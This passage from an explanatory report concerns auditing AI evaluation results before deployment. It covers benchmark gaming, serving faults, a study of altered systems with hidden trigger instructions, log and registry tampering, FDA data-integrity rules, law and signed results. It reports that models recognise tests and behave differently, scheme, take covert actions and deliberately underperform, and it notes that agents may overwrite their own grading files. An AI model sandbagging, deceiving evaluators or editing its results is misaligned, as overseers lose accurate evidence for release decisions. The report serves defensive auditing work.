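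Meta had a partial defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the entry's name included "Experimental". The score and the label were accurate, but a reader could easily mistake 1417 for the score of the downloadable Maverick. If Meta had published a hash of the tested weights, anyone who downloaded the model could have checked whether it was the one tested.

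The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. It also treats a pre-release score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Those votes are better evidence than the company's written confirmation because they are based on the released model itself.

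Labels can also be wrong by accident. In a June 2026 correction to its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) said it had described a change to a benchmark's grading that the published runs did not yet include. A gate that relied on the description would have attributed the scores to the wrong scorer.

### Results from an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of a model saved during training. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that its results come from the final snapshots "unless otherwise specified", and that external evaluators test different iterations, such as ones with or without harmlessness training. An auditor therefore has to check whether each result is an exception.

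Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that an early checkpoint schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Apollo did not evaluate the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic expected that version to do better and may have been right, but Apollo's result could not show this.

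A reassuring result from an early checkpoint has the same weakness, although developers have less reason to question it. Repeating the evaluation on the release candidate fixes the problem in both cases.

### Faults in the serving software

A developer can release exactly the weights it tested and still give users a different system. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025:

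- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing.
- A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English prompts.
- New code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next token. The bug appeared only with certain models and batch sizes, and could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

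Comparing weights would not have revealed any of these bugs. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. The company has since developed more sensitive ones, and it planned to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Faults like these are dangerous for a capability gate if they affected the server that ran the 500 tasks but not the one serving the public, because users would then get a stronger model than the one tested. If M-12 had such faults only after release, users would get a weaker model, which would not undermine the gate. The auditor should find out which servers handled the run and whether they had a known fault that day. Anthropic serves Claude on three types of hardware, each with its own optimisations, so testing on one does not rule out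 a fault on another.

### DIB-Bench: looking for changes in the outputs

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor without hashes can detect a changed system from its answers. Its benchmark, DIB-Bench, measures "deployment-integrity blindness", which occurs when an evaluation accepts the outputs of a system that differs from the declared one.

The researchers described each system by six components and recorded a hash of each in a list called a manifest. They compared the original system with six versions that each had one component changed. To make these versions, they substituted another model, added unauthorised instructions to the system prompt or the retrieved material, made a restricted tool appear safe, changed the supporting software, or edited answers after the model produced them.

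Each version attempted 120 synthetic tasks covering factual questions, policy decisions, tool selection, keeping secrets and planted probes. Across three pairs of models and three random seeds, this produced 7,560 scored examples. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a rule-based scorer and two language-model judges accepted.

| Version | Rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
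| Original | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Model substituted | 95.2 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| Prompt altered | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Tools altered | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Retrieval altered | 89.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| Software changed | 97.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Answers edited | 61.9 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Mean of the six altered versions | 88.6 | 89.3 | 94.1 |

Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting altered systems, because mean acceptance of those systems rises from 88.6% to 94.1% as evaluators get stronger. They attribute this to stronger evaluators being better at recognising correct answers, which the altered systems mostly still gave.

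The evidence for that trend is fairly weak. Both language models also accepted more of the original system's outputs than the rules did. The gap between the original and the altered versions is 9.0 points for the rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano, so it does not shrink steadily as the judges get stronger. The evidence is much clearer that none of the three could reliably identify an altered system. When asked to look for signs of departure from the declared policy, GPT-5-nano flagged 54.0% of the original system's outputs and 52.6% of those with an altered prompt.

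The tests worked where they probed the behaviour that had changed. For example, editing the answers made the system fail every task about secrets and every planted probe under the rule-based scorer. But a substitution can also improve a score. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B raised acceptance from 92.8% to 100%.

### Why some changes leave nothing to detect

The paper's theoretical argument doesn't depend on which judges the researchers chose. Let *A* be the original system and *B* the altered one. For a given input, the total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any set of outputs. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if their outputs never overlap. Let ε be the average of this distance over the inputs in the test. For any method that examines *N* independent outputs:

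|P(flags *B*) − P(flags *A*)| ≤ *N*ε

If ε is zero, the right-hand side is zero for any *N*, and no auditor can do better than chance because both systems produce the same outputs with the same probabilities. If ε is 0.0001, an auditor with 500 outputs can flag the altered system at most 5 percentage points more often than the original.

When ε is above zero, enough outputs will reveal the change. The proof shows that (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) outputs suffice for an error rate of δ if the auditor knows what difference to look for. For an ε of 0.016 (eight tasks in 500) and an error rate of 5%, that is about 29,000 outputs, though a well-chosen test may need far fewer.

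Since ε covers only the inputs in the test, a serious change in behavior on other inputs can go undetected. Su and colleagues showed this by adding an instruction that took effect only when a request contained a particular trigger. On the ordinary tasks, the altered Qwen2.5-7B system made exactly the same decisions as the original, but on 58 requests with the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful. The figure was 48% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B.

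Matching decisions on 120 tasks cannot prove that ε is zero. The theorem also assumes that the auditor samples inputs passively. An auditor who searched for triggers might find one, although finding a rare one could take a very long time.

### What a manifest of hashes adds

Comparing manifests requires no system outputs. In the main study, it identified the changed component in every altered system and raised no false alarm on the original. The study's design guaranteed this perfect score, because each alteration changed an item listed in the manifest.

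The manifest comparison passed two systems even though each had a changed component that was missing from the manifest. In one, raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs. In the other, altering the chat template, which formats a conversation before it reaches the model, changed 77.5% of outputs. When the researchers hid the trigger instruction in the template, neither the ordinary tasks nor the manifest revealed it, and 86% of outputs on triggered requests were harmful. Adding the template to the manifest would let the comparison detect template changes, but other components could still be missing, so the evaluation record should state what the manifest covers.

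Manifests can also flag harmless changes. Rewording the system prompt caused a mismatch even though every decision stayed the same. A mismatch is therefore not evidence of tampering, but it should stop an automated gate until someone has reviewed the change. A match is only as trustworthy as the process that produced the hashes, since someone who can alter the system may also be able to alter an unsigned manifest.

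If M-12 ran on another company's service, the auditor could not compute the hashes and might try to identify the model from its answers instead. Su and colleagues tried this with 40 probing questions and chose correctly among three options 76.7% of the time. The two models they compared gave identical outputs on 37.5% of the questions. This method also cannot detect changes to the other five components.

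The 94.1% comes from tests on small models, with at most 20 billion parameters, and mostly synthetic tasks, using alterations designed to preserve the outputs that the tests checked, so it does not estimate how often auditors would miss a real change. The same pattern did appear on two public benchmarks. On one, which tests whether models call tools correctly, the altered systems passed 99.9% of the time and the original 100%.

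### When a result should expire

A result applies to the system that produced it, and developers keep changing their systems after release. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in products built around its models. None of them affected the underlying service through which developers reach the models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium.
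- On 26 March, it released a feature that should have cleared old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made the feature clear it on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages.

The third change showed no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later included one on which both models tested scored 3% lower. If that means three percentage points, the same drop for M-12 would be 15 tasks, almost twice its margin. If the developer had tested M-12 with such an instruction and released it without one, the record would have understated the danger.

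Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. An expiry rule for M-12 could apply the same principle to other components:

| Change after the test | Capability result | Safeguard result |
|---|---|---|
| Further training or quantisation | Expires | Expires |
| New tools, more reasoning effort or longer inputs | Expires | Expires |
| Edited system prompt | Expires | Expires |
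| Changed safety filter | Stands if the test ran without filters | Expires |
| New serving software or hardware | Needs a comparison run | Needs a comparison run |

This is deliberately strict, and a developer might reasonably exempt a corrected spelling mistake if a person reviews it. For a comparison run, the developer would repeat a fixed set of tasks on the old and new software under realistic load. Identical results would support keeping the old score, but only for the behaviour those tasks cover.

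The gate should compare the manifest in the evaluation record with that of the release package, and later changes to the live system should go through the gate again. M-12's 30-day limit is a poor substitute for these checks, because someone could edit the prompt an hour after the test. The limit is still useful as a backup, since components missing from the manifest may change unnoticed and attackers may find better ways to use the same model.

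### Models that recognise a test

A result can describe the system being released and still be a poor guide to how it will behave in use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from self-driving cars. Companies testing cars in California had to report how often the automated system disengaged, but they chose different vehicles, routes and conditions, so even accurate counts could not show whose cars were safer.

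An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment with a honeypot, a task that offers an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

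The line changed only what the model was told. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some of the other attempts, so even 34% could be lower than its rate in real use.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about the possibility that it was being tested raised the model's rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

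Apollo also cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of test recognition in the model's internal states 6.5% of the time but in its written reasoning only 0.8%. Searching M-12's transcripts for the word "test" would therefore miss many cases of test recognition. Apollo uses these findings to argue that outside evaluators need access to models' reasoning and internal states. Apollo is an outside evaluator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the o3 experiment would have been impossible without such access.

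Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that test recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. An auditor cannot correct a score for the effect without such an estimate.

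Despite these results, bad behaviour in a test is still informative, perhaps more so if the model knew it was being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", yet still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed. Recognising a test often changes a model's behaviour only partly. o3 still acted covertly in 18.6% of cases after researchers inserted the thought that it was in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, an Apollo researcher suggests that the model may have several competing considerations, or that editing its visible reasoning leaves other signs of awareness in place.

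The main worry for a deployment gate is a model that tries to look safe when it recognizes an evaluation. Such a model would fail dangerous tasks on purpose and refuse attacks more carefully than usual, making both a capability gate and a safeguard gate more likely to approve release. If recognizing the evaluation lowered M-12's success count by a tenth, the count would otherwise have been about 102, and the gate would have stopped the model.

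If the record is accurate, the auditor can conclude that M-12 completed 92 of the tasks under the recorded conditions, and so can do at least those. The 408 failures do not show that M-12 is incapable of the other tasks. The auditor also cannot infer that M-12 did not recognise the test just because the transcripts never mention one.

The auditor can ask for two further runs, one that explicitly tells M-12 it is being tested and one in the most realistic setting the developer can build. A large difference between the results would show that the score depends on whether M-12 recognises that it is being tested, and the gate should then use the result that implies more danger. A small difference would be only mildly reassuring, because M-12 might have recognised both runs as tests. The developer could also suppress the internal signals associated with test recognition and repeat the evaluation.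 When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

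## Testing who can change a result and whether changes leave a trace

Suppose M-12's run ended with 107 successes, a rate of 21.4%, but someone changed the record to 92 before the gate read it a week later. An auditor who recomputed the rate from the log would notice the difference, unless the same person had changed the log too. So the auditor also has to find out who can change the numbers before the gate reads them, and whether a change would leave a trace.

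### Where a score can change

| Place | What someone could do there | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation log | Edit task scores, or replace or delete the file | Compare the log with a copy made when the run ended |
| Script that creates the record | Change the cutoff or the filter | Read the code's history, then run the approved version on the original log |
| Evaluation record | Type in a new total, or upload another run's record | Recompute every field from the original log |
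| Model registry | Attach the record to a different model, or change its label to "approved" | Compare the entry with the log and the reviewer's own notes |
| Gate settings | Raise the threshold, or point the gate at another file | Compare the launch settings with the release policy |

Relabelling a record is easy to overlook because every number stays correct. If M-11 had 92 successes and M-12 had 107, someone could open the gate by changing "M-11" to "M-12" on the older record. A recount would still confirm the 92 successes, so the auditor also has to check the model identifier against the log.

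All of these comparisons depend on the original log, so as soon as the run ends, the developer should copy it to a place where the people who handle the evaluation record have no write access. A gate that calculated the rate from that copy would be safer still, because changes to the evaluation record would no longer affect its decision.

### Listing who has write access

The auditor should export the permissions from the storage system, the registry, the code repository and the pipeline, because staff often don't know who has access. For example, the head of evaluations might expect six people to be able to change M-12's record, but the export might show 31 because someone gave a whole engineering group access during an outage and never removed it.

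Some people can change a result without write access to it. They may be able to edit the script that writes the record, start a pipeline that has write access, or grant themselves write access. The auditor should list them alongside the people who already have it.

The auditor next marks everyone who gains if M-12 passes, including the product team waiting for the launch and anyone whose bonus depends on it. Evaluation staff may also gain, for example if their manager runs the launch. If twelve of the 31 people work on the release, this doesn't show that any of them changed a score, but the auditor can no longer rely on the access controls and has to test the record directly.

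Changes are harder to trace to a person when a program makes them through a service account. The storage system may record that an account called "eval-pipeline" replaced the file at 14:05, without showing who started the pipeline. The auditor needs the pipeline's own history to find that out.

AI agents raise the same difficulty if they work under an engineer's account, because their changes appear under the engineer's name. An agent told to fix a failing release pipeline might also edit the record to make the pipeline pass, even if nobody intended that. Each agent should have its own account, without write access to evaluation results. The auditor should also check whether the model under test can reach the log storage during the run, since some benchmarks have let agents overwrite the files used to grade them.

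### Trying to change a dummy record

The auditor can test whether the system enforces its permissions list by creating a dummy record with 107 successes in a test environment and confirming that the gate stops it. The auditor can then log in as a member of the launch team and try to change the total to 92.

If the storage system refuses the change, the control works for that account and that kind of change. The auditor should then try to delete the record, upload an older one and alter the label, and should repeat the attempts from a service account and an administrator's account.

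If a change goes through, the auditor looks for a log entry showing who made it, when, and what the old value was. An entry that records only that the file was updated would not be enough to restore the 107. Amazon's cloud audit service, CloudTrail, doesn't record changes to individual stored files unless someone has turned that feature on, so there may be no entry at all.

The auditor then waits to see whether anyone notices the change. An alert that someone reads the next morning is no use if the gate runs an hour after the change. Managers should approve the test, but the staff who handle alerts shouldn't know its date.

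An administrator will probably be able to make every change, so someone else should control the log of changes. Otherwise, the administrator could also erase the evidence.

Test environments often have looser permissions or less logging than the real system. The auditor has to compare these settings in both environments before applying the test result to M-12's actual record.

### How Inspect records an edited score

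Inspect's `edit_score()` function lets users correct the score of a single task. In UK AISI's example, a user called "anthony" changes a score to 0.95 because of a bug in the model grader. The function keeps the original score and every later one, with the author and reason for each edit. It also adds an event to the task's transcript and, by default, recalculates the totals. These changes stay in memory until the user saves them with `write_eval_log()`, which overwrites the original file unless the user chooses a different location.

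UK AISI describes the result as a complete audit trail. That is true if everyone makes their changes with `edit_score()`, but Inspect does not require this. The saving function accepts a log however the user altered it. Inspect can also store logs as JSON, a plain-text format that anyone with write access can change in a text editor. UK AISI acknowledges this in its advice on handling other people's logs: "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it".

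The edit history is stored in the file whose changes it records, so anyone who can rewrite the file can also rewrite the history. Each entry has an author's name and an optional reason. The name is plain text, as UK AISI's reference pages show, so the name "anthony" proves only that someone entered it.

There are several ways to turn 107 recorded successes into 92, and they leave very different traces:

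| Change | Trace inside the log | How an auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit 15 scores with `edit_score()` | Old scores, times, authors and any reasons | Read the score history |
| Change 15 scores and the total in a text editor | Possibly none | Compare the log with a protected copy |
| Change only the total in the log's header | Task scores still add up to 107 | Recount the successes |
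| Replace the file with another run's log | Possibly none | Check the run's identifier, the bill and any earlier file versions |

The third route is easy because Inspect can save the header, which holds the metadata and totals, without rewriting the tasks. A script that reads only the header would then copy the false total into the evaluation record.

The storage system therefore has to protect the logs. UK AISI warns that files in Hugging Face's storage buckets can change and suggests using a separate folder name for each shared run to avoid accidentally overwriting earlier logs. Amazon's S3 can go further by keeping old versions of a file or locking a file against changes for a fixed period.

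Inspect also offers a conditional save on S3, which succeeds only if the file still has the version identifier the user expects. If two reviewers correct the same log, the check stops the second from unknowingly overwriting the first one's work. It doesn't prevent deliberate changes, because it is optional and a user can look up the current identifier before saving.

### Honest mistakes while editing

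A reviewer who corrects a log in good faith can still leave a wrong total in it. Suppose the log shows 92 successes and the reviewer finds eight more among the failures. To save time, the reviewer turns off automatic recalculation, which Inspect allows for a series of edits, and then forgets to recalculate the total at the end. The task scores now add up to 100, but the total is still 92 and the gate opens.

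A misspelled score name could have the same effect. If `edit_score()` can't find a score with the given name, it creates a new one. This leaves the old score unchanged, and the gate may still use it. An auditor who recounted from the task scores would catch the missing recalculation, but would catch the misspelling only if they noticed the extra score.

Even when a correction is well documented, its history may not reach the gate. Inspect provides a quick way to read a summary of each task, but these summaries contain only the current value of each score. If M-12's script builds the evaluation record from them, a total of 92 after fifteen edits looks the same as an unedited total of 92. The record should include the number of edited scores and the original total, so that the gate can stop for a review when the original and current totals differ.

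### Marking a result invalid and running it again

Someone can also lower a score without entering a new one. According to UK AISI's reference pages, when a user marks tasks in an Inspect log as invalid, a batch of evaluations automatically retries that log and tries to reuse the results that are still valid.

Suppose M-12 has 100 successes, one more than the gate allows. An engineer doubts ten of them and marks them invalid, so those tasks are retried. If M-12 succeeds on each of these tasks nine times out of ten, there is a 65% chance that it fails at least one in the retry, which lowers the total to 99 or less and opens the gate. The engineer may have had real doubts about all ten, but retried only tasks on which the model had succeeded, so the total could fall but not rise.

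The evaluation framework Inspect records who marked a task as invalid, but the function that reverses the marking doesn't require that information. The auditor should therefore compare the original log with the log from the retry, task by task.

### Why a total ban on edits would be unsafe

Banning all edits to a log would block legitimate corrections. If M-12's grader has a bug that missed eight successes, the correct total is 100 and the gate should stop the model. Under a ban, the total would stay at the incorrect 92 and the gate would release the model. Staff would probably also start keeping corrections in a spreadsheet, where they would be harder to audit.

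It is better to leave the original log unchanged and save corrections in a copy. A second person who doesn't gain from the release should approve them, and the gate should receive both the original and corrected totals. The approver needs to consider all the corrections since the original run together, because eight people could each approve one harmless-looking change from success to failure and together turn 107 successes into 99.

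Requiring approval only for changes that open the gate would require fewer reviews and let engineers quickly correct errors in the cautious direction. However, a change that leaves the gate closed can reduce the number of further changes needed to open it. If the log shows 120 successes, changing 15 of them leaves the gate closed, but changing only six more would then open it.

### Tags and metrics in a model registry

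A result may go from the log into a model registry. MLflow, a widely used open-source tool with a registry, keeps a metric's earlier values when someone records it again, although the run's summary shows only the latest. A tag holds a single value, so setting it again replaces the old one. An alias is a name, such as "champion", that points to one version of a model, and users can move it to another version.

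Suppose the developer stores M-12's success rate as a tag because tags are easy to search. If someone changes "21.4" to "18.4", the registry entry alone won't show the old value. Storing the rate as a metric would preserve the 21.4, but a gate that reads only the latest value would still use 18.4. An alias called "approved" needs at least as much protection, because if the deployment system loads whichever version has that alias, moving it releases a model.

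Inspect tracks changes to tags more carefully. A reviewer can change a log's tag from "needs_qa" to "qa_passed", and UK AISI says the log then keeps the original run's tags and a list of every later edit and who made it. This history has the same limits as the score history. If a script copies only the current tag into the registry, the history remains only in the log.

Some registry fields, such as the approval status in AWS's SageMaker registry, have to be editable. The auditor should test who can change that status and whether the people who want the launch are among them.

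### Deleted and repeated tests in drug laboratories

Drug manufacturers have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. They make medicines in batches, and whether a batch can be sold depends partly on laboratory results. A failed test can therefore cost the company money, much as 107 successes would prevent M-12's developer from launching.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its expectations for these records in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). CGMP stands for "current good manufacturing practice", the minimum rules for making drugs. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains regulations that are.

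FDA defines an audit trail as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record that lets a reader reconstruct how someone created, changed or deleted data. Inspect's editing functions produce a history that meets most of that definition, but the history isn't secure if the people using them can also rewrite the file. FDA says it is unacceptable to store electronic records in a way that allows manipulation without a permanent trace.

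Many laboratory results come from chromatography, which separates a sample into its ingredients and plots each one as a peak. A chemist can make a peak look smaller or larger by moving the plot's baseline. Similarly, moving the cutoff for M-12's grades from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the result but not the raw data. FDA expects the laboratory to follow a written procedure when it reprocesses such data, and to keep every result, not only the last. If M-12's developer rescores the log three times, it should likewise keep all three sets of scores.

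FDA calls repeating tests until one passes "testing into compliance." It has sent warning letters citing companies that disguised the practice as the check that equipment is ready before an official test. These companies ran the check with samples of the actual product, so they could see whether it would pass before any result counted.

An AI developer could do this almost without noticing, by running all 500 tasks on M-12 to "debug the pipeline" and starting the official run only once the score looked good. Under FDA's rule for laboratories, a sample used to check the equipment should come from a different batch. To prevent the same problem, a developer could debug its evaluation on an older model and practice tasks.

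A laboratory may throw out a result if it has a documented and scientifically sound reason, but the staff who decide on the batch still receive the original result along with the investigation. Under the same rule, whoever approves the release of M-12 would see both the 107 and the 92, and the reasons for the difference.

Several other parts of the guidance carry over with little change:

- **Administrators.** People who can alter files and settings should be independent of those responsible for the content.
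- **Shared logins.** Staff may share an account that can only view data, but not one that can change data, because nobody could tell who had made a change.
- **Numbered forms.** A laboratory can issue blank forms in numbered sets and account for every one, including spoiled forms. Inspect names its logs by time, task and identifier, so a deleted log leaves no obvious gap. A scheduler that numbered the runs in advance would expose one.
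- **Timing.** Reviewers should read the changes along with the rest of the record, and before release if the record itself needs review by then. A quarterly review of M-12's edit history would come too late.

FDA also wants data saved at each step, including data from aborted tests, instead of at the end of a series. The same concern applies to the Inspect setting that controls how many tasks run at once. Running more tasks at once speeds up an evaluation, but Inspect then writes finished tasks to the log less often, so more of them can be lost if someone interrupts the run. If an engineer stops a run after seeing a worrying number of successes, some of those successes may be missing from the log.

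FDA's data-integrity rules had not stopped companies from breaking them. In its 2018 guidance, FDA said its inspections had increasingly found violations, leading to warning letters, blocks on imports and court-approved settlements. Better detection could explain part of the increase. An AI developer that only writes similar rules into its policy should expect less compliance than FDA gets with inspectors.

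### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Drug manufacturing records and AI evaluation logs differ most in their legal status. FDA inspectors can read and copy the records that its rules require, including an email that authorises the release of a batch. US law treats a drug as adulterated if the company didn't follow good manufacturing practice, so the company can face legal action even when the drug is fine. An altered evaluation log has no comparable effect on an AI model's legal status.

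Corrections are also more common in AI evaluations than in laboratory analyses. FDA says most laboratory analyses shouldn't regularly need reprocessing, because the methods should already be accurate. M-12's tasks and graders may be only weeks old, and SWE-bench Verified showed that even tasks engineers have checked can be flawed. If every rescored task required a full laboratory-style investigation, reviewers would have little time left for suspicious changes. A developer could reserve such investigations for score changes that make release more likely.

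M-12 can use software tools, so its developer also has to worry that M-12 might edit its own test results. Drug laboratories don't face this risk with the tablets they test.

### What developers must keep by law

The European Union, California and New York all have rules on evaluating the most advanced models, but these rules contain much less about protecting the results than the FDA's rules do.

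The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. A code of practice explains how to meet them. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary but is the default way to show compliance. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models.

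The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that providers that sign the code commit to keeping detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years. For models with systemic risk, the Act itself requires documentation of the evaluation methods and results, and AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* places this requirement under Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter. But a detailed record of M-12's evaluation could still consist of a report giving the result of 92, without the log or its edit history.

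The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, with effect from 27 July. The amendments mainly postpone duties for "high-risk" AI systems, ban certain sexual-image systems and simplify paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a disclosure, reporting and transparency law. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

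Under SB 53, a developer that removes sensitive information from a published document must keep the removed information for five years. The law's disclosure section contains no general requirement to keep the evaluation logs behind the document.

New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The original RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have made large developers record the specific tests and results used in their required assessments, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have kept the record for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

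The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the article containing the testing rule and replaced it with text much closer to California's. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments and results, but the only information they are explicitly required to keep is again what they redact, which they must keep for five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* lists this wording as taking effect on 1 January 2027.

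Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If someone changed M-12's 107 successes to 92 and the developer published the lower figure, that statement could be materially false. But both laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that had tested its record would have a better claim to that exemption than one that let 31 people edit the record and never reviewed the changes.

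In New York, a large developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own published safety framework, so a written promise to protect evaluation results could become enforceable. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, one-tenth of the maximums in the original act. The state office in charge of the law can adopt further rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

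Federal law may eventually replace some of these duties. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reported in September that Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive framework. California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state obligations by following qualifying federal standards.

M-12's developer would do well to follow New York's repealed rule voluntarily, because questions about a model may come up years after its release. It should also keep the edit history and access logs, which even the original act didn't mention, for the same period. Without these records, an investigator could replicate the test and still not know whether the gate had read the original result.

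## Signed and hardware-attested evaluation results

Access controls and edit histories protect M-12's result only if someone has set them up properly, and the gate reads neither. The gate can directly check a digital signature, which shows who issued an evaluation record and whether anyone has changed it since.

Signing uses a private key and a linked public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce a signature from the exact bytes of a file. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the file. Changing one digit in the file makes the check fail, and nobody has a practical way to make a new valid signature without the private key.

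### Signing M-12's result

Suppose M-12 succeeds on 102 of the 500 tasks, a rate of 20.4%, so the gate should stop it. A signed result would reach the gate like this:

1. Before the run, the gate issues a random number for this release, called a nonce.
2. The evaluation runner, the program that carries out the run, hashes the weights it loads, the task files and the scorer.
3. When the run ends, the runner hashes the log, counts the successes and writes everything into one record.
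4. A signing service signs the record immediately. Nobody who wants the release can use its private key.
5. The gate checks that the signer is on its approved list and that the signature fits the record.
6. The gate hashes the release package and compares the result with the model hash in the record. It also compares the task and scorer hashes with the approved ones, and checks the date and the nonce.
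7. Only then does the gate compare the success rate with 20%.

The record could be as short as this (the values are invented and the hashes shortened):

```
{
  "model": "M-12",
  "model_sha256": "7c1e...a94f",
  "tasks_sha256": "b203...51de",
  "scorer_sha256": "e88a...0c37",
  "log_sha256": "19f4...d6b2",
  "successes": 102,
  "tasks": 500,
  "success_rate": 20.4,
  "finished": "2026-11-02T16:40:00Z",
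  "nonce": "5d90...c1e8",
  "signer": "eval-runner"
}
```

Someone who wants the release now has to get 18.4% past the gate.

| Attempt | What the gate finds |
|---|---|
| Change 20.4 to 18.4 | Signature fails |
| Also change 102 to 92, so that the numbers agree | Signature fails |
| Sign the edited record with another key | Signature fits, but the signer is not on the list |
| Remove the signature | No signature, so the gate refuses the record |
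| Substitute M-11's signed record | Signature fits, but the model hash is wrong |
| Substitute an older signed record for M-12 | Signature fits, but the nonce is wrong |
| Change the log before the runner counts the successes | Nothing wrong |
| Add another key to the gate's list of signers | Nothing wrong |

The last two attempts succeed because they happen in parts of the process that the signature doesn't protect. The auditor still has to test who can alter the runner and who can change the gate's list.

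A gate should report a failed signature separately from a high score. Both stop the release, but a high score means M-12 needs extra safeguards, while a failed signature means someone should investigate.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a similar order of checks. The user of a model first checks the signer's identity against a policy, then the integrity of the files, and then any further claims, which can include a benchmark score. The paper also advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. Scores should be signed early for the same reason. If a script on an engineer's laptop writes M-12's record and then requests a signature, the engineer can change 102 to 92 before the record is signed and still get a valid signature on the wrong number.

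The signing service should accept records only from the evaluation runner. If it signs any file an engineer sends, an engineer could get a false result signed even though the key is secret.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on M-12's record shows that the approved runner reported 102 successes for these files, and that the record hasn't changed since. The signature is just as valid if the scorer missed eight successes, or if the 500 tasks have little to do with real cyberattacks. CoSAI likewise notes that signing a model does not guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness. Signing ties a claim to an identity, and users can trust that identity less if the claim turns out to be false.

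In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) dismisses a provider's signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". This is a serious problem for a customer or regulator who suspects the whole company. It matters less for an internal gate, where the usual worry is that one team will change another team's number, because the launch team can't sign a changed number with the runner's key.

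A signature on one run also gives no information about other runs. If M-12 scored 102 on Monday and 92 on Tuesday, both records could have valid signatures. The gate can address this by issuing a single nonce per release. The developer can still practise as often as it likes, but only the official run counts, so repeating the evaluation no longer improves M-12's chance of release.

The developer could get around this by abandoning an official run that looks bad and asking for a new nonce. The gate should therefore record every nonce it issues and hold the release until someone has explained any nonce that has no matching result.

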